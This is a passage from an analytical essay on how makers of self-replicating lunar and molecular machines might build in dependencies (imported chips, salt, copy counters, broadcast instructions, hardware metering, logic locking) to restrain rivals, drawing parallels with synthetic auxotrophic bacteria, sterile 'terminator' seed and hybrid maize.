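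The plan starts with about 7.7 tonnes of equipment: a power station, five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The team's figures add up to about 390 kilograms of electronics, or 5 percent. This first set can't copy itself, but it makes cruder machines. Each later generation makes better ones, until the industry no longer needs anything from Earth.

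The early machines are heavy because the Moon's first refineries produce poor alloys. The model represents this with a "crudeness factor", the mass of a machine divided by that of its first-generation equivalent. A machine with a factor of 2.5 weighs two and a half times as much and takes correspondingly longer to make.

| Generation | Crudeness factor | Electronics made on the Moon | Main supplies from Earth |
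|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | None | Complete machines |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | None | Boxes of electronics; robots |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | A few crude components | Boxes of electronics; robots |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 90% | Chips; cameras, computers, motors and sensors for robots |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 95% | Chips, including those for the first lunar chip-making machines |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 99% | The last 1% of electronics |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 100% | Nothing |

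The six generations include 2.5, which works alongside 2.0 and makes a wider range of materials. Metzger and colleagues chose the percentages as targets; they are not results of the model. To reach them, the third generation builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment, and the fourth sets aside 10 tonnes of metal to reinforce dust-free laboratories for making chips. The first lunar chips would be less advanced than those from Earth, but good enough for lunar machines.

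In Metzger and colleagues' model, an industry that builds new machines at the maximum rate, with two years between generations, needs 41 tonnes launched to the Moon and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and up to 100,000 robots. At half that rate, it needs only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. The slower industry's mass stays near 100 tonnes and starts growing exponentially only after it achieves full closure. They estimate that this delays the benefits by about eight years.

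They also ran the model without lunar chip-making, and again without any lunar electronics. In both cases the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially, and they conclude that even tiny chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. If electronics make up 5 percent of the machinery, as they do in the first set, 40,000 tonnes of machinery contains roughly 2,000 tonnes of electronics, nearly fifty times the total launched in the fast case.

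Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough". It leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying people on Earth to operate the robots. It also assumes that 3D printing will improve and that robots will gradually learn to work without close supervision. In a test with slower robots, the launched mass rose to 83 tonnes because the industry needed more robots from Earth in its early years. The team thought that giving the industry another six to eight years could avoid this increase.

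The growth rate depends heavily on printing speed and sunlight. In their two main cases, Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, although commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the slower speed, a generation could take up to ten years to make the next. They expected casting and other methods to speed this up. They also assumed a site near one of the Moon's poles with enough sunlight to work 70 percent of the time. At 40 percent, growth falls by more than a factor of ten.

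Turyshev recalculated what the first set of machines could make and got the same 24.5 tonnes a year under the original assumptions. With slower printers, less sunlight and a fifth of the parts unusable, annual output fell to 2.24 tonnes. The first set could make a second-generation set, which is 2.5 times as heavy, in about nine months at the higher rate, but would take more than eight years at the lower rate. Slower growth would reduce how many chips the industry needs each year, but not how many it needs for each new machine.

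### Keeping a complete version

A maker that wants to use vitamins to restrain its rivals therefore has to keep the same parts from limiting its own industry. It could ship vitamins from Earth while its industry is small, since the first four doublings in the 100-tonne example need only 15 tonnes of them. After that, it would have to send rapidly growing shipments, slow its growth, or develop a complete version of the machine and keep it for itself.

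A maker can keep a complete version without putting a chip plant in every unit. Metzger and colleagues suggest that a single laboratory on the Moon could make chips for machines at many sites. They avoid the term "self-replicator" because their industry is a network in which no single set of machines has to contain everything. A maker could run the laboratory itself and sell units that depend on it. Its own industry could keep doubling as long as chip production kept pace, while a customer with no other source of chips could add units only as fast as the maker sold it chips.

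This arrangement requires the maker to achieve full closure first, which most designers postpone because it is so difficult. The chip laboratory would also be a more valuable target for a rival than any of the units sold, because whoever captured it would no longer need the maker's chips.

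## Dependencies built in on purpose

A maker that keeps a complete replicator for itself must still choose what to leave out of the units it sells. Engineers have suggested substances ranging from invented molecules to table salt, mostly to stop machines that get loose. No such machine is available to test, so the practical evidence comes from living things. Biologists have built bacteria that cannot grow without an artificial nutrient, and seed companies have long sold plants whose saved seed is worth less than the seed the farmer bought.

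### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with molecular nanotechnology, helped to run a workshop in California to draft safety rules for molecular machines that nobody could yet build. In the version of these Foresight Guidelines that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The drafters suggested several ways to ensure this:

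- The machine depends on a single artificial fuel.
- It needs artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in any natural environment.
- It has a termination date.
- Its control signals run through the whole device, so that pieces of it do not work separately.
- It needs broadcast transmissions to replicate, or even to operate.

A machine that runs out of vitamins can't copy itself but can go on working. A machine without fuel stops altogether, so the maker could use fuel to control production as well as growth. But a factory uses fuel all the time, so the maker would have to produce it cheaply and in bulk, and another company could probably learn to do the same. On the Moon, the designer would also have to give up free solar power.

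A termination date needs no supply line, but it needs a clock that the holder can't reset or replace. Running the control signals through the whole machine would mainly hinder salvage, because a rival couldn't just move the controllers from a captured machine into new machines.

By 2004 the Foresight Institute had broadened the rule about vitamins to say that any self-replicating machine should need information, materials, components or exotic energy sources that are "available only where deliberately provided". The same version advises manufacturers to avoid replicators if they can. They could instead combine specialised molecular tools in a factory, and a tool removed from the factory would be inert, like a light bulb out of its socket.

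These rules are mainly meant to prevent accidents, but the drafters also considered people who might copy the machines without permission. They recommended encrypted instructions to discourage "irresponsible proliferation and piracy", and designs that limit proliferation and make replicators traceable. Developers were to guard their designs and, where possible, share the ability to make replicators only with responsible parties that had accepted the Guidelines.

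Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes replicators with several layers of such controls as inherently safe, compared with those that have none. But he warns that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" can get round most embedded controls, and that defending against one may require active monitoring. He notes that governments can partly control nuclear technology by limiting access to fissionable material, but mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. A vitamin is an attempt to make replicators depend on a scarce material that the maker can guard.

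### The vitamin architecture

Freitas and Merkle's "vitamin architecture", in which something essential comes only from outside, is the general form of a deliberate dependency. They say such a system is safe because someone can physically separate the replicator from a vital resource. This works well for an escaped machine, which has left its supplies behind, but a rival will try to bring the machine and the resource back together.

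Freitas and Merkle's design for a molecular assembler shows how small the resource can be. The machine would build mostly with carbon and hydrogen from acetylene. They calculate that to copy itself, it would also need 30 atoms each of silicon and tin (or a similar element) for the tips of the new machine's tools. These atoms would arrive in about a dozen specially made molecules over a replication cycle of roughly 12 days. Products made only of carbon and hydrogen would need no vitamins, so someone who ran out of vitamins could still make those products but couldn't make another assembler.

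A gram of silicon contains enough atoms for about 7 × 10²⁰ copies, and both elements are easy to buy, so the supply of atoms would not be the obstacle. The maker's control would depend on the special molecule being hard to synthesise, and on never letting a holder have a bottle of it.

Some engineers favour vitamins because they also make replicators easier to build. Freitas and Merkle argue that a replicator that needs no ready-made parts seems unnecessary, harder to develop, and possibly dangerous. Chirikjian's safeguard is to send computers and lasers from Earth. He compares such parts to the nutrients a living thing needs and calls them "intentional bottlenecks". The designer gives up nothing by supplying computers this way as long as the machine couldn't make them anyway.

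### Salt and asteroid metals on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben give the most detailed proposal for a material dependency in a space replicator in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*. They propose several layers of protection against runaway replication, modelled on the layered air defences that the Royal Navy developed after the Falklands war. Two of the layers are "kill switches" that cut off supplies. Earth would control the supply of sodium chloride (common salt), and a central depot at the Moon's south pole would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid remains.

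Ellery's factory would use salt to make other chemicals. Reacting it with nitric acid would produce hydrochloric acid, which dissolves lunar minerals to separate aluminium compounds from silica. The chlorine also goes into calcium chloride, which is melted to form the bath where an electric current strips oxygen from metal oxides. Sodium carbonate, also made from salt, helps to grow quartz crystals and extract selenium, and another chlorine compound is an intermediate in making silicone plastics and oils.

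The asteroid metals mostly end up in finished parts. Tungsten hardens cutting tools and forms the hot electrodes in Ellery's vacuum tubes. Nickel and cobalt go into magnets and special alloys, and selenium makes sensors respond to light. Ellery and Eiben list what the factory would lose if either supply stopped:

| Function | Lost without salt | Lost without asteroid metals |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets | Ferrite magnets |
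| Electronics | None listed | Vacuum-tube electrodes; alloys for wiring and magnetic shielding |
| Sensors | Light-sensitive elements; quartz sensors | Light-sensitive elements |
| Metal production | Renewal of the electrolysis bath and its electrode | None listed |
| Tools and other materials | Clear glass, silicone plastics and oils, soil binder, drilling mud | Tool steel |

They conclude that losing these supplies would cripple the whole industrial system. That conclusion applies to the factory as they designed it, and a rival could change the design.

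### Could a rival do without the salt?

The Moon has both of the elements in salt, sodium and chlorine. Sodium oxide makes up about 0.4 percent of lunar soil, so a cubic metre contains roughly 5 kilograms of sodium. Chlorine is much scarcer, and Ellery's lecture on his lunar design, *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (2021), gives an average of 30 parts per million, plus or minus 20, or 50 grams per cubic metre.

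A kilogram of salt contains 0.61 kilograms of chlorine. At 30 parts per million, a rival would need to process at least

0.61 kg ÷ 0.00003 ≈ 20,000 kg

of soil for each kilogram of salt. Across Ellery's range of concentrations, the figure runs from about 12 to 61 tonnes. Only about 120 kilograms of soil would be needed for the sodium. By comparison, a kilogram of copper takes about 75 tonnes of soil in Freitas and Gilbreath's calculation.

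A rival would mainly need heat to recover the chlorine. Ellery plans to collect gases from soil by heating it to 700°C, which he expects to release about 90 percent of its volatile material. If warming a kilogram of soil by one degree takes about a kilojoule, heating 20 tonnes takes around 14 gigajoules. A mirror that delivered 100 kilowatts of sunlight would supply that in about 40 hours. These rough calculations assume that a rival could recover all the chlorine and none of the heat.

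Suppose a 10-tonne factory needed 100 kilograms of salt to get started. The rival would have to heat about 2,000 tonnes of soil, and the mirror would need more than five months of continuous sunlight. In Ellery's lecture, a factory of that size takes six months to build a copy of itself, so collecting the salt would take about as long as building the factory. A second mirror would halve the collection time. The rival would also need to add equipment to capture the chlorine, which makes up a tiny share of the gas. But Ellery's factory already heats soil to obtain carbon, and the same soil contains about a quarter as much chlorine as carbon.

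A rival with access to a rocket could avoid the problem by bringing salt from Earth. At the launch price Ellery assumes, $750,000 a kilogram, 100 kilograms would cost $75 million, or 1 percent of the $7.5 billion he gives for landing the first factory. The maker can withhold its own salt, but any country with a coastline can supply more, so the switch depends on who controls transport to the Moon.

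### Recycling and other ways to make metal

Salt is also a weak dependency because the factory would recycle its imported reagents, as Ellery proposes in *Lunar Demandite*. The reactions in his lecture show how much chlorine comes back when the factory extracts aluminium from anorthite, a common lunar mineral:

CaAl₂Si₂O₈ + 8HCl + 2H₂O → CaCl₂ + 2AlCl₃·6H₂O + 2SiO₂

2AlCl₃·6H₂O → Al₂O₃ + 6HCl + 9H₂O

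The first step uses eight units of hydrochloric acid. Heating the aluminium chloride in the second step returns six of them, so three quarters of the chlorine can be reused in the next batch. The other quarter stays in the calcium chloride, which the factory needs for its electrolysis bath.

Once the bath is full, the factory has to recover this last quarter too. Otherwise each kilogram of aluminium would tie up 1.3 kilograms of chlorine, the amount in 44 tonnes of soil. One standard method reacts calcium chloride with sulphuric acid, which Ellery's factory already makes, to release hydrochloric acid. Small losses would still add up, but if recycling worked well, cutting off the salt would affect only the starting batches for new factories, and existing ones could keep running.

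Making the aluminium wire that Ellery reported in 2025 took two rounds of hydrochloric acid, so the physical evidence for his process comes from a route that needs chlorine. But his lecture and his paper with Eiben both include a way to get aluminium oxide without chlorine, by reacting carbon with anorthite at 1,650°C. The rival would still have to turn the oxide into metal without the calcium chloride bath. One way would be to melt lunar soil and pass a current through it, as Blue Origin plans to do.

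Losing the magnets would not necessarily stop the motors either. Without salt, the factory could not make its aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets, but Ellery and Eiben do not list ferrite magnets among the losses. Ellery's motor with wire coils throughout needs no permanent magnets. A rival's engineers could find these alternatives in Ellery's publications.

The metal supply would probably be harder to replace, because every new factory contains some of the tungsten, nickel and cobalt, and a rival can't recycle metal that is still part of a working machine. But the source would be difficult to guard. Ellery expects about a quarter of the material in an impacting asteroid to survive at or near the crater, and counts 670 lunar craters more than 10 kilometres across. He suggests looking for ore near the northern rim of the South Pole–Aitken basin. If many craters contain usable ore, a maker that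 holds one depot can stop only the machines that can't get ore elsewhere.

Ellery and Eiben add that the salt switch would not be possible on Mars. They don't explain why, but Martian soil is around half a percent chlorine, more than a hundred times the share in lunar soil, so chlorine is far easier to get there. A replicator that needs imported salt on the Moon could therefore stop needing imports if its holder moved it to Mars.

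The two researchers considered the more drastic measure of building all the machines in one central factory and not letting them replicate. Closing the factory would stop production, although existing machines would keep working. They rejected the idea as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. A maker trying to restrain a rival might still sell units that can't replicate, but a customer would then be buying an ordinary factory.

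### A limit on the number of copies

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) observes that supply switches, which need a supply line, would not work for a self-replicating interstellar probe, and he proposes a counter inside the machine instead. He takes the idea from telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time most human cells divide. The cells stop after about 50 divisions, a number known as the Hayflick limit.

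Ellery's replicator would keep its building plans in magnetic memory, with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before making a copy, the parent would physically remove one cell from its own tail. It would then build a blank memory with an equally short tail and copy the plans into it. When no cells remained, replication would stop. If each machine makes r copies per generation and the tail allows m generations, the final population is

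P = (1 + r)ᵐ

If each machine makes two copies per generation, one machine grows to about 1.6 million after 13 generations. A maker that wanted to sell a customer a small, fixed industry could set m, the number of generations, to 3, and the customer would end up with 27 machines.

The weak point in this design is that each parent makes two copies with equal tails, so the machine needs a second counter to stop each parent after the second. If that counter fails, replication can run out of control, which Ellery compares to cancer. As a backup, he proposes a computer virus that would activate if a parent began a third copy in one generation and would disable the parent's control circuits by rewriting their settings.

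The cap has a more basic problem against a holder of the machine. The replicator has to make magnetic memory for every copy, so it already has the equipment to make more blank cells. A holder who understood the design could build a memory with a longer tail and transfer the plans to it, or remove the step that shortens the tail. The holder would not lack any material and would have a working example of every part involved.

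### Bacteria that need an artificial nutrient

Researchers have tested vitamin dependencies in bacteria but not in machines. Freitas and Merkle cite a gut bacterium engineered so that it can't make thymidine, a building block of DNA. It lives in the gut, where thymidine is available, and dies within 72 hours outside it. An organism that can't make a nutrient it needs is called an auxotroph. Ordinary auxotrophs can sometimes survive by taking the nutrient from their surroundings or from other organisms, so biologists looked for a nutrient that isn't found in nature.

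Two teams reported such "synthetic auxotrophs" in 2015. Cells read genes in three-letter units called codons, nearly all of which stand for one of the 20 standard amino acids or for "stop". Both teams started with a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* in which biologists had replaced all 321 copies of one stop codon with another. This freed the first codon to stand for an artificial amino acid, which the cell can't make and has to absorb from its food.

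Rovner, Haimovich and colleagues tried putting the free codon into 22 genes that the bacterium needs to live (*Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, 2015). Their most notable strain had it in three of these genes. Without the artificial amino acid, the strain could not make the proteins properly and did not grow. The team kept about 100 billion cells without the amino acid, for 7 days on plates or 20 days in liquid, and found none that could grow without it.

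Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, used a computer to redesign the interior of essential enzymes so that the enzymes needed biphenylalanine, a bulky artificial amino acid, to hold their shape. In the best strains, they found no escapees among about a trillion cells over two weeks. US guidelines for containing engineered microbes set a limit of one escape in 100 million cells.

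Escape is so rare because each cell has several dependencies at once. If one cell in 10 million lost a given dependency by mutation, and three dependencies failed independently, only one cell in 10²¹ would lose all three. But a single change may defeat them together. For instance, a mutation can make a cell read the free codon as an ordinary amino acid wherever it occurs, so Rovner and colleagues deleted genes that could mutate in this way. A maker that gave a replicator three vitamins would have to check for a similar shared weakness, such as one supplier that sells all three.

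In a later, longer experiment, Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues grew three populations of the bacteria for 100 days while gradually reducing the biphenylalanine (*Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, 2021). None escaped the dependency, but the bacteria evolved to grow normally at a tenth of the original concentration. If a replicator came to need a tenth as much of a vitamin, a fixed stock would last about three more doublings.

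Biologists have since applied the method to more heavily altered bacteria. In *A swapped genetic code prevents viral infections and gene transfer*, Nyerges, Vinke and colleagues (2023) made a strain that resists viruses, then made it depend on an artificial amino acid because it might otherwise outcompete wild bacteria. In *Engineering a genomically recoded organism with one stop codon*, Grome, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) freed two codons for two different artificial amino acids, which could allow future strains to depend on a separate supply of each.

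These impressive results are the only direct measurements of how reliably a built-in vitamin dependency lasts in something that actually replicates, but their scale is limited. A trillion bacteria fit in about a litre of dense culture, so an industrial tank could contain a thousand times as many cells as Mandell and colleagues tested.

### Why an engineer can succeed where mutation fails

Mutation changes a cell at random, and the cell has to survive each step. A biologist can instead plan the repair of a bacterium with three altered genes by reading the published design, ordering DNA with the original versions and putting all three back in one project, using much the same tools that the designers used to remove them.

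The biologist may not need to do that, because chemical suppliers sell biphenylalanine. Another option is to engineer the bacterium to make an artificial amino acid itself. Mehl, Anderson and colleagues had already done this with a different amino acid in *Generation of a Bacterium with a 21 Amino Acid Genetic Code* (2003). Their bacterium made it from simple carbon sources and built it into its proteins.

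The measured escape frequencies are therefore the chances of escape per cell in a population without help. They can't be converted into the chance that a laboratory would fail or into a replacement time.

A replicator might be harder to repair than a bacterium, because its holder may not have the plans and a chip is harder to make than a short piece of DNA. That difficulty comes from the missing part and the maker's secrecy, and resistance to mutation adds little to it.

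### Sterile seed

Crop seed is closer to the case of a maker selling to a customer, because farmers can copy what they buy. A wheat farmer who keeps part of the harvest can sow it the next year without paying the seed company again. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way to prevent this. Critics called it "terminator" technology.

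The patent *Control of plant gene expression* (Oliver and colleagues, 1998) describes a plant with a toxin gene that would act only late in seed development. A stretch of DNA blocks the gene. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in a chemical trigger, which causes an enzyme to cut out the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop grows normally, but the harvested seed is sterile. The company doesn't treat its own breeding stock, so it remains fertile.

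This is almost exactly what a maker of replicators would want. The customer gets a productive unit that can't reproduce, while the maker keeps a complete version. The company could also use the same plant for both and decide at the point of sale which kind each seed will be.

No company sold seed made with terminator technology. Farmers' groups and campaigners objected that it would force poor farmers to buy seed every year. In October 1999 Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, publicly promised not to commercialise sterile seed. In 2000 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving such seeds for field tests until there was enough scientific evidence about their effects. Freitas and Merkle mention that the technology also had only limited technical success. They describe a related method in tobacco, intended to stop engineered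 plants from spreading their genes. The plants could fertilise themselves indefinitely, but if they crossed with ordinary tobacco they produced seeds that could not grow.

The public fight over sterile seed showed that buyers and governments may refuse a dependency that only benefits the seller. A state buying a replicator would have even more reason to object, because its whole industry could depend on the maker's goodwill. The fight took place before the technology was ready to sell, so it didn't show how hard it would have been for a determined plant breeder to get around the sterility.

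### Hybrid maize

Farmers accepted a weaker dependency in hybrid maize in return for higher yields. Breeders create two inbred lines by making maize plants fertilise themselves for several generations. The inbred plants are small and yield little, but a cross between two well-chosen lines is much more productive than either. *90 Years Ago* (Crow, 1998), a short history of hybrid maize, reports that the hybrid share of Iowa's maize rose from under 10 percent in 1935 to over 90 percent four years later.

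The hybrid's own seed does not breed true. Its offspring inherit different mixtures of the parents' genes, so the plants are uneven and lose part of the extra yield. The geneticist Sewall Wright gave a formula for the average yield of the next generation:

F₂ = F₁ − (F₁ − P)/n

F₁ is the yield of the hybrid, P is the average yield of its inbred parents, and n is the number of parent lines. If a cross between two lines yields 12 tonnes per hectare and the parents average 4, saved seed yields about 8 tonnes. The farmer can still plant it, but loses a third of the crop and is usually better off buying new seed.

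A replicator might have a dependency like this if copies made without the maker's parts worked less well. A customer who cares about profit would probably keep buying the parts, but a rival might put up with poor machines for a few years to become independent of the maker.

The seed company doesn't have to sterilise anything, so its control depends on keeping the two parent lines to itself. But it has to grow them, usually in ordinary farmland. In May 2011 a Pioneer employee found a man on his knees in an Iowa field that the company had just planted with parent seed. The man was with Mo Hailong, who worked for the Chinese agricultural company DBN. US prosecutors accused Mo and others of taking inbred seed from fields in the Midwest and sending it to China. Mo pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets and in 2016 was sentenced to three years in prison.

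When the US Justice Department announced the charges in 2013, it estimated the loss of a single inbred line at five to eight years of research and at least $30 million. The department wanted to show serious harm, but its estimate gives some idea of what a rival could gain by stealing the missing part instead of developing it. A company with both parent lines could produce the same hybrid every year without any biological obstacle.

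### What would make a strong material dependency?

A maker choosing a vitamin to restrain a rival would want it to meet five conditions:

- **Necessary:** a copy without it doesn't work, or works so badly that even a patient rival gains little from making one.
- **Unavailable locally:** the rival can't find it in the soil where the machine works, or buy it from someone else.
- **Hard to make:** producing it takes equipment or knowledge that the rival would need years to acquire.
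- **Hard to design out:** no substitute part or process does the same job well enough.
- **Consumed by every copy:** each new machine takes its own supply, which the rival can't recycle or share.

No candidate meets all five conditions everywhere.

| Candidate | Necessary | Unavailable locally | Hard to make | Hard to design out | Consumed by every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt in Ellery's lunar factory | For the published process | No; chlorine is thinly spread | No | Probably not | Mostly a recyclable starting batch |
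| Asteroid metals | For the published design | Depends on who controls the ore | Needs mining and refining | Partly | Yes |
| Artificial amino acid in bacteria | Yes | Absent in nature, but on sale | No | No, for a biologist | Yes |
| Parent lines of hybrid maize | For full yield | Yes, unless stolen | Takes years of breeding | Yes, at the same yield | No; a grower can multiply them |
| Modern control chips on the Moon | Yes | Yes, without shipments from Earth | Yes | Uncertain; simpler electronics are unproven | Yes, though machines may share some |

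Chips come closest, provided that the rival can't buy them from Earth. A rival that can import ordinary chips only has to adapt them to the machine, so the maker would need a chip that no other company could supply. While the maker still imports chips itself, it loses almost nothing by leaving a chip plant out of the units it sells. Once all its factories can make chips, it has to build a deliberately inferior model for sale and persuade customers to buy it.

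## Withholding instructions instead of parts

A maker could also sell a replicator that can make all its own parts but contains no instructions for doing so, as in Freitas and Merkle's broadcast architecture. The maker then ships no parts and controls growth by deciding which instructions to send.

### Constructors without plans

Von Neumann's machine, living cells and the NASA group's lunar factory all carry their own plans. Freitas and Merkle point out that a replicator doesn't have to. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer stores the plans and works out every movement. Many simple machines called constructors carry out the movements, and only these machines replicate.

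The idea comes from work on molecular machines. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed replacing onboard computers with broadcast instructions, which could travel as pressure changes. Merkle first wanted each constructor to store just enough of the broadcast to keep it busy until the next one. By the end of 1992 he had moved all the computing into a large central machine. Freitas and Merkle recount that he called the remaining constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to carry out a command to move an arm by one nanometre.

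Such constructors are smaller and simpler than machines with their own computers, and they can switch to a new product as soon as the broadcast changes. Because they can't work alone, Freitas and Merkle call the architecture "inherently safe". They use the term for a replicator that can't survive mutation or evolve and doesn't compete with living things for resources, a definition that doesn't mention theft. A constructor has no stored plan that could mutate.

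Freitas and Merkle compare constructors to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. A cell may contain up to ten million ribosomes, which follow instructions that arrive as RNA copied from the genes. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle cite, blocking the RNA for a particular protein cut its production by 98 percent. But ribosomes also build proteins from the RNA of viruses, which have no ribosomes of their own and use the cell's to reproduce. A rival could similarly use a constructor that can't check who sent a command.

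### An instruction can be used again

Each new machine uses up its own vitamins, but anyone who captures an instruction can reuse it without limit. The rival with 15 tonnes of vitamins had to stop at 16 units. If its machines needed only instructions, one complete recording would be enough for any number of units, and the rival could play it to all its machines at once.

The rival might record the radio signal or the electrical commands that reach the motors. Encrypting the radio signal doesn't protect the motor commands, because they must be decrypted before a motor can act on them.

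A recording of the instructions is most useful to a rival if the machines work without individual corrections. Suppose a drill wears down and the central computer responds by moving it two millimetres further forward. Replaying that command with a new drill would make the hole too deep. The rival would need recordings of many builds, or would have to work out how the computer chooses its corrections. But a maker that sends one broadcast to a million constructors can't correct each one. The same instructions have to work for all of them, so a recording probably would too.

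The maker could broadcast instructions for products but not for the replicator itself, so that it never sends anything worth recording. The customer would then have a versatile factory that couldn't grow. If the maker also sells the ability to grow, it risks giving away the replicator's instructions the first time the factory copies itself.

Even without a recording, the holder has a working example of every part. Measuring the parts gives their shape and composition, but may not reveal a gear's heat treatment, the order of assembly or how much error a bearing can tolerate. Watching the machine at work would fill some of these gaps. In 2016, engineers at the University of California, Irvine, reconstructed the shape of a key with about 90 percent accuracy from the sound of the 3D printer that made it. A key is much simpler than a factory, but the experiment shows that a running machine can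 reveal part of its instructions.

### How far away the maker can be

A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. The NASA group thought that workers on Earth could control a lunar factory directly, or that a computer on site could handle routine work under human supervision. A round trip to the asteroid belt takes roughly 20 to 70 minutes, depending on where the asteroid and Earth are in their orbits.

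The delay matters whenever the sender has to see the result of one step before choosing the next. Suppose building a copy involves 10,000 such steps, one after another. Waiting for signals would add about seven hours on the Moon and about nine months at an asteroid with a 40-minute round trip. Working on several parts at once would reduce the delay, but a jammed drill would still be stuck for 40 minutes before help arrived.

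A maker could put the central computer near the asteroid, but then a rival could capture the computer and the plans with it. The maker could also give each machine more autonomy, sending a command such as "make a bearing" instead of instructions for a thousand small movements, and letting software on the machine do the rest. But that machine would already contain most of what a rival would want to know about making bearings, which is why less abstract instructions should be safer, as Freitas and Merkle expect.

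A rival that has recorded the instructions or written its own can avoid the delay by putting a computer next to the machine. The delay makes the broadcast architecture easiest to run on or near the Moon, and a maker with customers in the asteroid belt would have to store most of the plans on board.

### Encrypted plans

A replicator that carries its own plans can carry them in encrypted form. The Foresight Guidelines recommend this so that any copying error would randomise the blueprint. In many modern ciphers, changing one bit of an encrypted block scrambles the whole decrypted block. A mutation would then produce nonsense instead of plans for a slightly different machine that might work better.

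This protection against evolution works even if every machine contains the key. Protection against a rival depends on keeping the key from whoever holds the machine, even though the machine has to use the key whenever it builds something. A rival that obtained either the key or one decrypted set of plans could keep using it, as with a recording.

In his comments on the Guidelines, Freeman Dyson was most interested in encryption "as a safeguard against hijacking". He wondered whether cells had evolved something similar to stop viruses from taking over their machinery.

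A maker can avoid relying on one reusable secret if each new machine needs its own activation. The permission for the tenth copy would not start the eleventh. Activation would limit growth as a vitamin part does, because each copy would use up one permission. But the maker could produce permissions at almost no cost and send them by radio.

### Metering chips

Chip companies have a similar problem with the factories that manufacture their designs. Many own no factory, so they send a complete description of a chip to an outside manufacturer, called a foundry. Once the foundry has prepared its equipment for that chip, it can make extra copies cheaply and sell them. *Hardware Metering*, a survey by Koushanfar, uses the term "hardware metering" for methods of tracking chips after manufacture.

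The first "active" version of metering, which keeps a chip from working until its designer unlocks it, appeared in 2007. Alkabani and Koushanfar, in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*, describe it with a small control circuit that moves between five states. The circuit stores its current state in five memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. Five cells have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so 27 are spare. The designer turns these into extra states that do no useful work, and the process then runs as follows:

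1. The foundry makes the chips. Tiny accidental differences between them give each chip its own random number.
2. When a chip is switched on, that number puts it into one of the 32 states, most likely a useless one.
3. The foundry reads the state and reports it to the designer.
4. The designer, who has the map of all the states, works out a sequence of inputs that leads from there to the normal starting state.
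5. The foundry stores that sequence in the chip, which can now start. Another chip will usually need a different sequence.

In this tiny example, about one chip in six would start in a useful state by luck. Real circuits have far more spare states. With 100 useful states and 30 memory cells, the chance is less than one in ten million. The designer can also add "black holes", states with no way out, to trap anyone who tries to guess the sequence.

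In a replicator, each new unit would send the maker its control chip's number, and the maker would reply with the unlocking sequence. The maker would know how many copies existed and could refuse to unlock the next one.

Alkabani and Koushanfar expected their most likely opponents to be rich foundries and foreign governments. They considered nine kinds of attack, such as copying the state of an unlocked chip into a locked one, and judged their own scheme, with added countermeasures, to be extremely resilient to all of them.

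### Logic locking

*EPIC: Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) introduced a related method that builds the lock into the circuit's calculations. The designer adds gates that each take one bit of a secret key as an extra input. If a bit is wrong, its gate can flip a signal inside the chip, and the chip gives wrong answers.

A small example is a circuit with three inputs that outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. A factory might use it to shut down a furnace when two out of three sensors report overheating. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) shows this circuit with two locking gates and the secret key 01. One gate passes its signal unchanged when its key bit is 0, and the other when its bit is 1. With the wrong key, the furnace might shut down when it is cold or keep running when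 it is too hot.

In EPIC, each chip also generates its own pair of cryptographic keys, and the designer sends it the secret unlocking key, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. An intercepted message is therefore useless for any other chip. But the unlocking key is the same for every chip of that design, so an attacker who works it out once can unlock them all.

In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (2015), Subramanyan, Ray and Malik tested whether attackers could work out such keys. ("Logic encryption" is an older name for logic locking.) They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their method needs the locked design and a working chip's outputs for a few carefully chosen inputs. All six locking proposals they examined were vulnerable, and they unlocked 418 of 441 circuits (95 percent).

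A long key did not help much, because the attack eliminates wrong keys in large groups instead of trying them one by one. *host 2015 paper and code online*, a post announcing the results, reports that the attack often succeeded even when designers had made the circuit 50 percent larger to fit the lock. The post explains that designers had invented simpler schemes because proper cryptography takes up too much of a chip.

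The attack requires a working chip. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) calls this a strong assumption, since a foundry making a design for the first time may have no unlocked chip to test. But anyone who bought or captured a replicator would have an unlocked chip inside it.

### The contest since 2015

Designers responded with locks in which a wrong key gives wrong answers for only a few inputs. Each test then eliminates only one wrong key, so the SAT attack takes impractically long. But a chip with the wrong key also works correctly nearly all the time. That may be acceptable to a rival, especially one that can check the machine's output and repeat the occasional failed step.

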